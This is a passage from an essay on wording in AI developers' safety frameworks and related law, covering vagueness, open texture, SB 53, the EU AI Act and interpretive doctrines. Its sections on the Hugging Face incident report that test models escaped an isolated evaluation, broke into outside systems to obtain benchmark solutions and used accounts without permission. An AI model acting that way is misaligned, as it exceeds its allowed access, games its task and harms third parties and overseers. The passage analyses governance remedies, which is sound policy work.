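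Naming the councils had also guaranteed less than it seemed to. "Such as" made them examples, so DeepMind could have used a fourth body, and "and/or" allowed it to use only one. Only the AGI Safety Council had a fixed task, which was to "periodically review" how DeepMind implemented the framework. Version 3.0 drops that task too, although it has "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review each updated version and DeepMind's assessment of the framework.

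Version 3.0 gives less detail about who carries out the review, but it requires a review for more releases. Version 2.0 required an adequate safety case before "general availability deployment", whereas version 3.0 requires one before any external deployment of a model that has reached a critical level.

"Governance function" is more general than "governance body", since a function could be a committee, a department or perhaps a single manager. "Appropriate" is ambiguous between a general reading and a vague one. It could mean whichever function DeepMind has assigned to the job. On this reading the word is general but not vague, because anyone with access to the company's internal rules could look up which function that is. It could also mean a function that is suitable for the job. This reading is vague because, although the sales department is clearly unsuitable and an expert safety council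 is clearly suitable, a committee that includes both safety researchers and product managers may be a borderline case.

Version 2.0 already used the word "appropriate", so the problem predates the revision. But the three councils gave readers examples of what DeepMind considered suitable, and without them it is harder to tell which borderline cases count as appropriate. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison of developers published in November, still quoted the passage on the councils and labelled it "Version 2.0", perhaps because version 3.0 has no comparable sentence.

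Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) keeps the phrase "the appropriate governance function" and now also lets that function allow low-risk external releases, such as access for a few trusted testers, without a full capability assessment. In a new section on governance, DeepMind says that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but it doesn't name the body. If that is true, DeepMind has already chosen a reviewer and would only have to publish the name.

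Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most of the twelve frameworks they examined used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important actions, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) made a similar complaint about unclear decision authority, after several companies had updated their texts. Yet more specific wording seems feasible. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that copied the best practices found among the twelve would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%. They suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk do not exist yet.

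### What a list guarantees

The other revision concerned the evidence DeepMind uses to check its safeguards. In version 2.0, it wrote that the safeguards should be reviewed periodically, "drawing on information like" incidents of misuse, the results of continued testing, statistics about its monitoring, and updated analysis of threats. Version 3.0 refers only to "post-market monitoring", or monitoring after release, and does not list what this draws on.

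The effect of deleting a list depends on the words that introduced it. "Such as" gives examples, and "like" works the same way here. "Including" normally brings every named item within the duty while leaving room for others. Zhu bases a similar rule on a presumption that Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner describe in *Reading Law* (2012), that "include" introduces a list that is not complete. Suppose a developer "will review" the following information every six months:

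| Wording | Must it review incident reports? | May it review other information? |
|---|---|---|
| "information such as incident reports and test results" | No | Yes |
| "information including incident reports and test results" | Yes | Yes |
| "at least incident reports and test results" | Yes | Yes |
| "only incident reports and test results" | Yes | No |

"At least" is safer than "including", because some readers take "including" to introduce a complete list. "Such as" is still useful because it shows what kind of thing the author means. For example, a developer that reviewed only its own press releases could hardly claim to have used information "such as incident reports".

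The verb before the list matters just as much. DeepMind writes in version 3.1 that its safeguards "may include measures such as" training the model to be safe, monitoring its use and verifying users. Because of "may", the sentence would not commit DeepMind to any of these measures even if "including" replaced "such as".

This makes the removal of the list less important than it looks. The list began with "like", so DeepMind could have left out any one of the four sources without clearly breaking version 2.0. Zhu records both DeepMind revisions as weakenings, although the same study treats lists after "such as" as illustrative. The verdict is easier to defend on the ground that the revision also removed the statement that DeepMind should review its safeguards periodically. Version 3.0 provides only that they "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring".

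Version 3.1 restored one source by describing post-market monitoring as "including information about incidents" in the areas of risk the framework covers. "Including" makes incidents a definite part of the monitoring. But DeepMind still only "may" update its safeguards as a result, so it could study every incident and change nothing. That might be reasonable if the incidents were minor, but the text doesn't require DeepMind to explain why it changed nothing.

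### Three ways to redraft a general clause

**A minimum list** suits a duty where some items are clearly necessary and others may turn up later. DeepMind could restore its monitoring sources like this:

> At least every six months, Google DeepMind will review whether its safeguards still work. Each review will cover at least (1) reports of misuse and attempted misuse, (2) the results of tests since the last review and (3) new information about likely attackers.

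The list guarantees three sources without preventing DeepMind from using others. The main risk is that busy staff will use only those three. A list can also become outdated, so the yearly review of the framework should check whether each item is still useful.

**A named decision-maker** suits a recurring decision that one body can take each time:

> The Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council decides whether a safety case is adequate. No external deployment of a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level may begin until the council has approved the safety case. If another body takes over this task, Google DeepMind will publish that body's name before the body decides its first case.

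This version avoids "and/or", which would let the company send a difficult case to whichever council seemed most likely to approve it. The last sentence covers reorganisations, the usual objection to naming a body. Naming the reviewers does not show that they are independent or competent, since a clause could name the head of sales. The drafter may therefore also want to state who sits on the body, or who may overrule it. In its comparison, the Future of Life Institute describes a framework under which a "leadership team" decides whether to release a model, and notes that the team's membership is unclear.

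**Delegation with a deadline and a duty to publish** suits a choice that the developer cannot sensibly make yet. The text leaves the choice open but fixes when the developer must make it and tell readers:

> At least 30 days before the first external deployment of a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind will publish a list of the safeguards it has chosen and its reasons for choosing them. If it changes a safeguard before deployment, it will publish the change and the reason.

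This remedy is possible because a developer usually decides how to apply a general clause before it acts. Outsiders can then check what the developer did against what it chose, and can object before the release. One drawback of the deadline is that a company may discover a better safeguard in the last month and have to explain the change. If publishing the details would help attackers, the developer could publish a summary and give the details to a regulator or an outside auditor.

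One framework can combine the three remedies. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample text for developers, has separate headings for monitoring methods and for defining responsibilities, which makes it easier to list the sources in one place and name the people in another.

### Where breadth should stay

Broad commitments are most useful when the goal is stable but the best means keep changing. A framework that required a particular brand of security key, for example, could force a company to keep using it after someone had found a flaw in it. To protect model weights (the files of numbers that make up a model), DeepMind uses security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. It adopts the goals and principles behind each level but not RAND's list of concrete measures, which it expects to change considerably. RAND also warns that its measures should inform security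 teams' decisions, not replace them.

But if a commitment leaves the means open, its goal has to stay fixed. In version 3.1, DeepMind can accept a model's security if it reaches the recommended level, or if DeepMind "otherwise" assesses it as adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. This leaves the goal open as well as the means, and a company could defend weak security by pointing to equally weak competitors.

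DeepMind also explains in version 3.1 that it cannot always predict which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, and that it may choose them once a model reaches a threshold. That is a fair reason not to list the safeguards in advance, but it does not justify leaving the reviewer unnamed, because DeepMind can know which of its councils will review the next model before seeing that model.

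A general term in a trigger is often worth keeping too. "External deployment" covers a public app, a service for business customers and a private trial. If a drafter replaced it with a list of these three, the company could release a model in a fourth way without triggering a review. A drafter who wants to give examples should write "any external deployment, including private trials", which settles likely disputes without narrowing the duty.

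## Open texture and how to prepare for unforeseen cases

A broad trigger such as "any external deployment" works only as long as people can tell whether something is a deployment. Open texture is the possibility that a case will arise in which they can't, even if the word has never caused trouble before. A drafter cannot find such a case by rereading the clause, so most remedies are procedures for handling unforeseen cases.

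### Waismann's cat, friend and gold

Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in "Verifiability", a paper he gave at a philosophy conference in July 1945. He had belonged to the Vienna Circle, whose members held that a statement about the world has meaning only if observation could show whether it is true. Waismann objected that nobody can finish checking such a statement, because circumstances nobody has thought of might leave it unclear whether its words apply.

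Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, goes through Waismann's examples. Someone who says there is a cat next door can look at the animal, touch it and hear it purr. But if it then grew to a gigantic size, it would be unclear whether it was a cat. A man might walk across a room to shake a friend's hand, then see the friend vanish and reappear a few seconds later. It would be unclear whether he had seen his friend or an illusion. A metal might pass every chemical test for gold but give off a new kind of radiation, which would make it unclear whether it was gold.

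Gold is the most useful example for a drafter, because chemists have defined it precisely. But a definition limits a word only in the directions somebody has considered, and Waismann observed that "there are always other directions in which the concept has not been defined". He distinguished this open texture from vagueness. A vague word already has doubtful cases, and more exact rules can reduce their number, whereas "gold" may have none today and still acquire one tomorrow. Waismann made an exception for mathematics, because once a triangle's sides and angles are given, no discovery can make it doubtful whether the figure is a triangle.

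Even with a numerical threshold, a term in a safety framework is less secure against unforeseen cases than "triangle". "Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations" has a sharp boundary as long as everybody knows what counts as training a model. Suppose the drafter had never heard of merging, in which engineers combine two finished models into one. If each model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but nobody trained a single model with that many operations, so it is unclear whether the merged model was "trained" with more than 10²⁶.

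### Hart's park

Hart used the term in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where his best-known example is a ban on vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is doubtful whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra, and thought that every rule has both.

Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot get rid of the penumbra. They don't know what situations will arise, and so they have not decided what they want in those situations. Somebody who bans vehicles has chosen quiet over the convenience of drivers, but has probably not weighed quiet against children's pleasure in electric toy cars. Whoever decides that case has to settle part of the rule's aim as well as the meaning of "vehicle".

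Scholars disagree about whether Hart meant the same thing as Waismann. Hart cited "Verifiability" in his notes, and in a 1991 letter to the legal philosopher Brian Bix he described open texture as a feature of language. But he also wrote of "a fringe of vagueness or 'open texture'", as if they were the same, and his example of roller skates was easy to foresee in 1961.

Bix, in "H.L.A. Hart and the 'Open Texture' of Language" (1991), argued that readers had underestimated the difference. On his interpretation, Hart's case for judicial discretion is a policy argument for applying rules in a way that lets judges weigh the interests at stake in unexpected cases, and it does not depend mainly on the nature of language. Frederick Schauer, in "On the Open Texture of Law" (2011), doubts Hart's view that law has an open texture beyond that of the words in it. Thornton concludes that Waismann and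 Hart were writing about different things, and traces the confusion to the translation. Waismann's German phrase means "porosity of concepts". The English version, which the philosopher William Kneale suggested, leaves out the word "concepts", and this made it easier for lawyers to apply the phrase to rules.

Thornton is probably right about Hart's examples, most of which are ordinary borderline cases. But Hart's point about lawmakers' ignorance of the future is close to Waismann's, and it applies to anyone writing rules for models that do not exist yet.

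In an earlier book, Schauer also pointed out that a precise rule that now serves its purpose may stop doing so in new circumstances, even when the meaning of its words is clear. An ambulance is plainly a vehicle, but keeping it away from an injured jogger would defeat any sensible purpose the ban might have. The rule then needs an exception, which a clearer definition of "vehicle" would not supply.

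### Is it only vagueness in advance?

Waismann called open texture "something like possibility of vagueness", and a sceptic can go further and argue that it is just vagueness that nobody has noticed yet. On this view, a word can be vague even if nobody has met any of its borderline cases. "Young child" would still be vague in a town with no nine-year-olds. A giant cat was always possible, so "cat" had a borderline case before anyone noticed it. When such a case turns up, everyone may know all the facts and still not know whether the word applies, as with any other borderline case. Thornton cites Endicott as one of those who consider open texture irrelevant as a feature of law.

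The sceptic seems to be right about words, but a drafter can still prepare for some doubtful cases more easily than others. The doubtful cases of "young child" lie along a scale of ages, so the drafter can find them by going through the ages in small steps, and settle them by setting a cut-off age. Doubts about whether an animal is a "cat" might arise from its size, its behaviour or some property nobody has ever measured, and no single cut-off would settle them all.

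The distinction also affects what a reader can fairly criticise. A company that leaves "many" undefined could have been more precise when it wrote the text. It is less fair to blame a company for omitting a case that nobody had imagined, at least until that case has happened.

### "Deploy", "release" and "internal use"

The words for what a company does with a model are especially likely to fail in this way, because each combines features that have nearly always gone together:

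| Word | Features that usually go together | A case that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Somebody decides to put the model to work, and the model acts on real systems | A model under test escapes and acts on real systems, although nobody decided to put it to work |
| Release | The developer offers the model, and outsiders can run it | Thieves publish a stolen copy, so outsiders can run a model that the developer never offered |
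| Internal use | The model runs on the company's computers, and its effects stay inside the company | A model on the company's computers takes control of an account somewhere else |

Even when developers foresee a danger, their commitments can leave it unclear how a term applies to it. Developers have long worried about theft, for example, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework v2 (15 April 2025) has a detailed list of security controls. But v2 does not define "deployment", so a reader cannot look up whether a stolen model counts as externally deployed once strangers are running it.

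### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation on a benchmark called ExploitGym. To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and had left off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

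OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment without direct internet access. The models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test solutions, and broke in to get them. They also used accounts on four other services without permission. OpenAI attributes this to the models being fixated on the narrow goal of solving the benchmark. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and OpenAI's team noticed it separately. OpenAI then deactivated the prototype and encrypted it.

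Besides Anthropic's three cases, there was a similar incident at Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### Where v2 puts such a test

A test seems to count as development in v2, rather than internal or external deployment, but neither model was a typical model in development. OpenAI had just released Sol, so in the ordinary sense it had finished developing that model. The prototype was still under development, but OpenAI had no plan to deploy it externally. The lack of a plan matters because OpenAI can choose to bring a checkpoint under the framework early for risks "during development and prior to external deployment". That phrase could cover any model that hasn't been released, or only one that will be.

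OpenAI also has few duties during development unless a model is Critical. A model with High capability needs security controls, including network separation and workload isolation, which are relevant to a hacking test. But OpenAI describes its security practices as protection against "external and internal adversaries". An internal adversary has usually meant a disloyal employee or a spy on the staff, so it is doubtful that the phrase covers a model that attacks other companies from inside OpenAI's test environment. Elsewhere in v2, OpenAI mentions malicious actors, "either internal or external", separately from misaligned models, which suggests that it was thinking of people.

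Internal deployment is a worse fit, because OpenAI was measuring the models, not using them for its staff's work. The heading of Section 4.4 refers to "internal use", which would cover a test more easily, but the section itself covers only models that have reached Critical capability or may soon do so. The models acted on outside systems, as an externally deployed model would, but the test gave no one outside OpenAI access to them.

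In v2, OpenAI treats evaluation mainly as a way to discover danger and hardly considers that evaluation could itself be dangerous. It plans to test versions of its models that almost never refuse, but sets no rule about where those versions may run. OpenAI had thought about escapes, since an appendix gives "trying to escape a container" as evidence that a model does not follow instructions safely, but it had not stated which rules apply to a model that succeeds.

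The test therefore counted as development under v2, but v2 set no clear duties for development that matched the danger. The word "deployed" may never have become unclear. Deploying something normally requires a decision to use it, and OpenAI never decided to use these models on Hugging Face. If that is what the word means, the incident resembles the ambulance in the park. It is clear whether the word applies, but the rule fails to do what its authors presumably wanted. OpenAI would then have to amend the rule, because a ruling on the meaning of "deployed" would not help.

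### The research exemption in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar problem. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Article 2(8), as the safety lab Apollo Research quotes it, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026), but it is unclear whether a contained test becomes a real-world test when the model escapes.

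Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the exemption covers the incidents. He said that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). In his view, the legislators "never envisaged" agents escaping from tests, and it would be a stretch to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service.

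The Commission has given several answers that do not obviously fit together. It told Soares that a provider's duties last from the start of a model's large training run until the model is retired. It told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, depending on the case. According to Bot Mutiny, an unnamed official told Euronews, more narrowly, that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

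The first answer seems to cover a dangerous prototype that never leaves its test environment, but the official's answer does not. The official's answer also leaves out a prototype that escapes but affects only companies with no European business.

Much of the dispute is about whether the company's intention matters or only the effect. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built on ideas such as "placing on the market". Companies usually place products on a market on purpose, which supports Scannell's argument. The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaving a laboratory, and a virus is just as dangerous if nobody meant to release it. Gori also mentions the EU's product liability rules, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asks whether that should be enough,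 or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.

Scannell's argument is stronger for the prototype than for Sol, because the exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market. This matters because the prototype had the broadest confirmed role in the incident, according to a passage from OpenAI's technical report quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). Andrš argues that the Act may still cover models that a company never releases.

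The argument also assumes that the break-in was part of the testing. In one sense it was, since the models were still trying to solve the benchmark. But testing normally happens in an environment the testers control, and here they continued the test on somebody else's computers. "Testing" is a better example of open texture than "deployed", because people can know exactly what happened and still reasonably disagree about whether the word applies.

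Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's requests for information include a question about whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December 2026 that the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Formal investigations could begin that month or in January.

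### Why a longer definition does not close the gap

OpenAI could define "deployment" at greater length, for example as making a model available to anyone outside the team that trains or tests it. This would not cover an escaped model, because nobody made it available. OpenAI could add "or allowing it to act on outside systems", but a company that had tried hard to contain a model could deny that it had allowed anything. The drafter might then remove "allowing" and write "or whenever the model acts on outside systems".

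That version covers the Hugging Face incident. It also covers a harmless model that downloads public software during training, but it may not cover a model that stays in its sandbox and persuades a tester to do something outside on its behalf. Every revision relies on more words, and words such as "acts" and "outside" can also fail in new circumstances.

A definition can still deal with known cases, even though the next surprise will probably be something different. An escaped test model is a known case since the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a new framework should state which duties apply to it.

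### Remedies and what they cost

**A stated purpose** tells whoever has to decide an unforeseen case what the rule is for. In Garner v Burr, the court could deal with a chicken coop on iron wheels because it had some idea why Parliament wanted pneumatic tyres. OpenAI does state a purpose in v2, which is to prepare for capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. But the Hugging Face breach came nowhere near severe harm as v2 defines it. A company could use this purpose to argue that the incident was not the framework's concern. A more helpful version would be:

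> These rules protect people and systems outside OpenAI from harm by models that OpenAI has built. They apply whether or not anyone at OpenAI intended the model to reach those people or systems. This purpose may extend a duty to a new case but never reduces a duty that clearly applies.

The last sentence is meant to stop a company from using a purpose to get out of an inconvenient duty. Stating a purpose still leaves some uncertainty, because a purpose broad enough to cover unforeseen cases will not settle all of them. It may also compete with another purpose, as quiet competed with children's play in Hart's park. For example, OpenAI's need to see how well a model can hack can conflict with other companies' need for protection from the test.

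**A cautious default** applies when a case does not fit any category. It differs from the rule about doubt for vague thresholds, which decides on which side of a known line a model falls. For example:

> If an activity is not clearly development, internal deployment or external deployment, OpenAI will pause it until the Safety Advisory Group decides which rules apply.

OpenAI did something similar after the incident. It paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet, then reviewed each workload before deciding whether it could resume. Such a pause delays harmless research as well as dangerous research, and it gives staff who want to avoid the delay a reason to insist that a strange case is clearly an ordinary test.

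Applying the strictest existing category to an unforeseen case, instead of pausing, can interfere with testing. Safeguards for external deployment may include training a model to refuse, and testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to hack. A better default for tests would require isolation and monitoring without changing the model's answers.

**A duty to review after surprises** requires the developer to reconsider its rules soon after an event it did not anticipate. In v2, OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year. It "can request" a fast track for urgent risks, but an incident does not oblige it to. After the breach, OpenAI promised to take the matter to the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee once it had finished investigating. OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed to reassess risks after serious incidents under the EU's code of practice,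 according to Soares.

Waiting for a serious incident may be too late. An internal OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox in late May, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The duty should therefore begin with a near miss:

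> If a model reaches a system that its testers did not intend it to reach, the testers will stop the test and inform the Safety Advisory Group within 24 hours. Within 30 days, the group will decide whether the framework covered the event and whether the framework's wording should change.

Most near misses will turn out to be trivial, so this takes a lot of staff time, and people may become careless about alarms or stop recording small surprises. A company that rewrites its rules just after an incident may also focus too much on preventing a repeat.

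**Published rulings** turn an unforeseen case into a familiar one. Hart thought that somebody facing a doubtful case has to ask whether it is sufficiently like a clear case in the relevant respects. A ruling tells readers which respects the developer considered relevant. OpenAI could publish one like this:

> A test model that reaches outside systems counts as externally deployed from that moment, because the people it affects need the same protection from it as from a released model.

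The reason for the ruling is as important as the result because it suggests how to treat cases the ruling does not mention, such as a stolen model.

Publishing a ruling carries legal and practical risks. Bot Mutiny reports that a non-profit organisation has sued OpenAI over the breach, and a ruling that the framework covered the test could give opponents useful evidence. The developer may have to withhold details until other companies have repaired their systems. A badly reasoned first ruling can also mislead people for years, and readers may not trust a company to judge its own conduct.

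Rulings also come only after the event. When the Commission told MLex that it would assess each incident case by case, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". A developer planning its next hacking test needs to know beforehand which rules will apply if the model gets out.

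## Who settles a disputed clause

A developer is usually the first to decide what its framework means, because its staff have to apply the text before outsiders know there is a question. In Preparedness Framework v2 (15 April 2025), OpenAI makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for the "final determination" in "cases of ambiguity about whether a model is covered". OpenAI seems to use "ambiguity" loosely, for any doubt about coverage, including doubts about unforeseen cases. The phrase could also cover doubts caused by general terms, although a term that is merely general rarely causes any.

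The rule applies only to coverage. Nobody disputed that v2 covered GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, so the rule could not settle whether that model needed misalignment safeguards. The group only advises OpenAI's leadership on that question, and a board committee oversees the decision. Any employee can report a possible violation or ask for a summary of the group's recommendation on a model, but v2 offers outsiders neither option.

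### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the state a role. The codified text, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. The developer has to describe its approach to ten subjects, such as thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, but it chooses what to promise on each, so it can limit what it must comply with by promising little.

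The full act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A large developer also must not make a "materially false or misleading statement about its implementation of, or compliance with," the framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was "reasonable under the circumstances".

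The good-faith exception covers only statements. If a developer honestly follows one of two reasonable readings and announces that it has complied, and a court later prefers the other reading, the exception may excuse the announcement, but it does not excuse the failure to comply.

The act does not specify whether a court should read a framework as its author intended or as a reasonable outsider would understand it. Courts must construe the act itself liberally "to effectuate its purposes", but that instruction does not cover the frameworks that companies write. OpenAI could argue that complying with v2 includes accepting the Safety Advisory Group's final say, so a model the group left out can never breach the framework. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, because it would let a developer comply simply by deciding that it had complied.

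A 1983 consumer protection policy of the US Federal Trade Commission holds a seller liable if a claim has several meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false. A California court that borrowed this approach could find a company's announcement of compliance misleading if it was true only on the company's own reading of the disputed clause, though the good-faith exception might still protect the company. Vague promises are also harder to use against a developer, since it is hard to prove that safeguards were not "appropriate".

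SB 53 also gives some weight to an employee's reading of a disputed clause. A developer may not retaliate against an employee responsible for managing serious safety risks for reporting a violation to the Attorney General if the employee has "reasonable cause" to believe it happened, even if the company reads the clause differently.

OpenAI could argue that SB 53 obliges it to comply only with its newer Frontier Governance Framework, because it says the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. But the act defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and version 2 of the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition too.

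### The European code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. Developers can sign it to help show they comply with the AI Act, although signing is not conclusive evidence. Signatories to its safety and security chapter commit to write a framework and to "implement the processes and measures outlined in their Framework".

The Code regulates the content of a framework more closely than SB 53 does. For the main risks, signatories must define "measurable" risk tiers based on what models can do. They must also review the framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and record any failure to follow it and the reasons for the failure. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of its approval. The Office can therefore question an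 unclear clause before anyone has a reason to dispute it.

Signatories to the Code also accept that its commitments should be read in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. They accept that this "purposive interpretation" is particularly important because AI develops so quickly. They must follow the AI Office's guidance when they interpret the chapter, and they agree to interpret the appendix on identifying risks in good faith "in instances of doubt", considering how likely and severe the harm is.

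All of this concerns the Code's own wording. A signatory that writes "appropriate" in its framework does not automatically adopt the Code's definition of the word. The Commission could argue that it should read frameworks purposively too, since the Code gives them the purpose of keeping systemic risks acceptable. A developer could answer that the drafters could have written a rule of interpretation for frameworks but did not. The Code's ten commitments contain no ban like California's on misleading statements, but the AI Act lets the Commission fine a company that gives it misleading information in reply to a request.

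"Good faith" means different things in these texts. In California it can excuse a false statement, and in the Code it describes how to read an appendix. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promised during the Code's first months to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time after signing to carry out every commitment. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

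### Older doctrines for unclear wording

Courts already have several ways of dealing with unclear wording, and each suits a different kind of room for interpretation. The match is only approximate, because judges do not sort their cases into vagueness, ambiguity, generality and open texture.

Contract law has a rule for ambiguity called *contra proferentem*. If a term has two reasonable meanings, the court prefers the one that is worse for the party who wrote it. Suppose an insurance policy covers "garages and houses built after 1990", and a fire destroys a garage from 1950. The date could apply to both kinds of building or only to houses. If the court could not settle the question any other way, it would apply the date only to houses, and the insurer would have to pay.

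A safety framework is not normally a contract, so this rule does not apply directly. But the reasons for the rule fit safety frameworks well, since the developer chose the words and could easily have removed the ambiguity. The Attorney General could ask a court to borrow the rule in a case under SB 53. The developer would probably reply that courts should read a text narrowly before imposing a penalty, so that people have fair warning, but that argument is weaker when the defendant wrote the text.

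American courts can apply the void-for-vagueness doctrine to a law that gives people no fair notice of what it forbids or invites arbitrary enforcement. They tolerate more vagueness where the penalty is civil, as it is in SB 53. The doctrine cannot apply to a company's framework, because the framework is not a law. A developer could try to use the doctrine against SB 53 by arguing that the state may not penalise it for breaking a promise as vague as "sufficiently minimize", even though the developer chose those words. If the argument succeeded, the companies with the vaguest frameworks would be the hardest to penalise.

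A general term leaves a party with a choice, and contract law often requires that party to choose honestly and rationally. In Braganza v BP Shipping (2015), an engineer had disappeared from a ship at sea. His employer did not owe a death benefit if, in its opinion, his own wilful act had caused his death, and the employer concluded that he had killed himself. The UK Supreme Court ruled for his widow by three votes to two, because the company had not had strong enough evidence for such a serious finding. A similar standard would suit general terms such as "third parties" and triggers such as "if we deem". Under that standard, a court could not replace the developer's choice merely because it preferred another.

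This doctrine also requires a contract, but a customer could create one by making compliance with the framework a condition of its purchase. The customer could then rely on contract law directly, though the rest of the public still could not.

Courts can use purposive interpretation for cases that nobody foresaw, as the judges did with the chicken coop in Garner v Burr. This is the easiest approach to apply to a framework, because it requires neither a contract nor a law to strike down. A safety committee can use it as well as a judge can. Its main limit is that a court may be unwilling to penalise a company for breaking a duty that the text did not clearly contain, even if the duty would have served the text's purpose.

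### Deference to agencies

An author who expects to decide what a text means has a reason to write it loosely. American lawyers have long argued about whether federal agencies write regulations loosely, since the agencies also apply them. Under *Auer* deference, a doctrine named after a 1997 case but dating back to a 1945 decision, courts accepted an agency's reading of its own regulation unless that reading was "plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation".

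John Manning set out the main objection in "Constitutional Structure and Judicial Deference to Agency Interpretations of Agency Rules" (1996). Congress loses control when it passes an unclear statute, because somebody else interprets it, but an agency that writes an unclear regulation keeps control, because the courts will accept its later reading. The agency can also change its policy by reinterpreting the old text, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. Manning wanted courts to interpret regulations for themselves and to give an agency's view only as much weight as its reasons deserved. Justice Antonin Scalia, who had written the *Auer* opinion, later shared this concern.

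The Supreme Court kept the doctrine but added new limits in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted disability benefits backdated to his first application. The regulation allowed this if the agency had overlooked "relevant" service records. Kisor had found records confirming that he had fought in a battle, but the agency had first refused him because he lacked a diagnosis. The agency took "relevant" to mean relevant to the reason for the refusal, while Kisor took it to mean relevant to the claim as a whole. An appeals court thought both readings reasonable and deferred to the agency.

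The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court, saying that a court must first try to work out what a regulation means from its text, structure, history and purpose. If it cannot, it may defer to the agency's reading only if that reading is reasonable, is the agency's official position, draws on the agency's expertise and reflects its "fair and considered judgment". A convenient position taken for a lawsuit does not qualify, nor does a new reading that unfairly surprises people. In 2020 the appeals court decided that the regulation was clear after all and ruled against Kisor without deferring.

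A safety committee could adopt similar limits. OpenAI published its reading of the disputed cybersecurity row in the system card for the model that benefited from that reading. A court applying *Kisor* would ask whether OpenAI had reached it through considered judgement or because it was convenient.

Only four of the nine justices joined the part of the opinion that uses "ambiguity" as broadly as OpenAI does. There the term covers careless grammar, subjects too varied to describe in detail and problems nobody could have foreseen. One example is whether airport rules on liquids and gels apply to a jar of truffle pâté, which looks more like a borderline case than an ambiguity. The four justices also rejected the claim that deference encourages vague regulations, finding "no real evidence" for it.

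American law on deference is still changing. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped requiring courts to defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but it left *Auer* deference in place, as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court to Revisit Stinson Deference* explains. In April 2026 the Court agreed to decide how far judges must follow the US Sentencing Commission's commentary on its own guidelines, according to *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026).

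### Walters's test

Walters (2019), in *The Self-Delegation False Alarm*, checked whether agencies wrote more loosely after *Auer*. He collected 1,218 major regulations that 28 federal bodies issued between 1982 and 2016, and used software to score their wording on four measures, with higher scores meaning looser wording.

| Measure | What the software counted | Mean before *Auer* | Mean after *Auer* | Closest kind of latitude |
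|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal vagueness | Words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" | 0.277 | 0.241 | Vagueness |
| Laxity | Words such as "may", minus words such as "must" | −0.603 | −0.462 | Weak verbs |
| Cognitive complexity | Signs of qualified, many-sided reasoning | −0.208 | 0.105 | None |
| Polysemy | Narrower and broader terms linked to each word | 4.63 | 4.40 | Generality |

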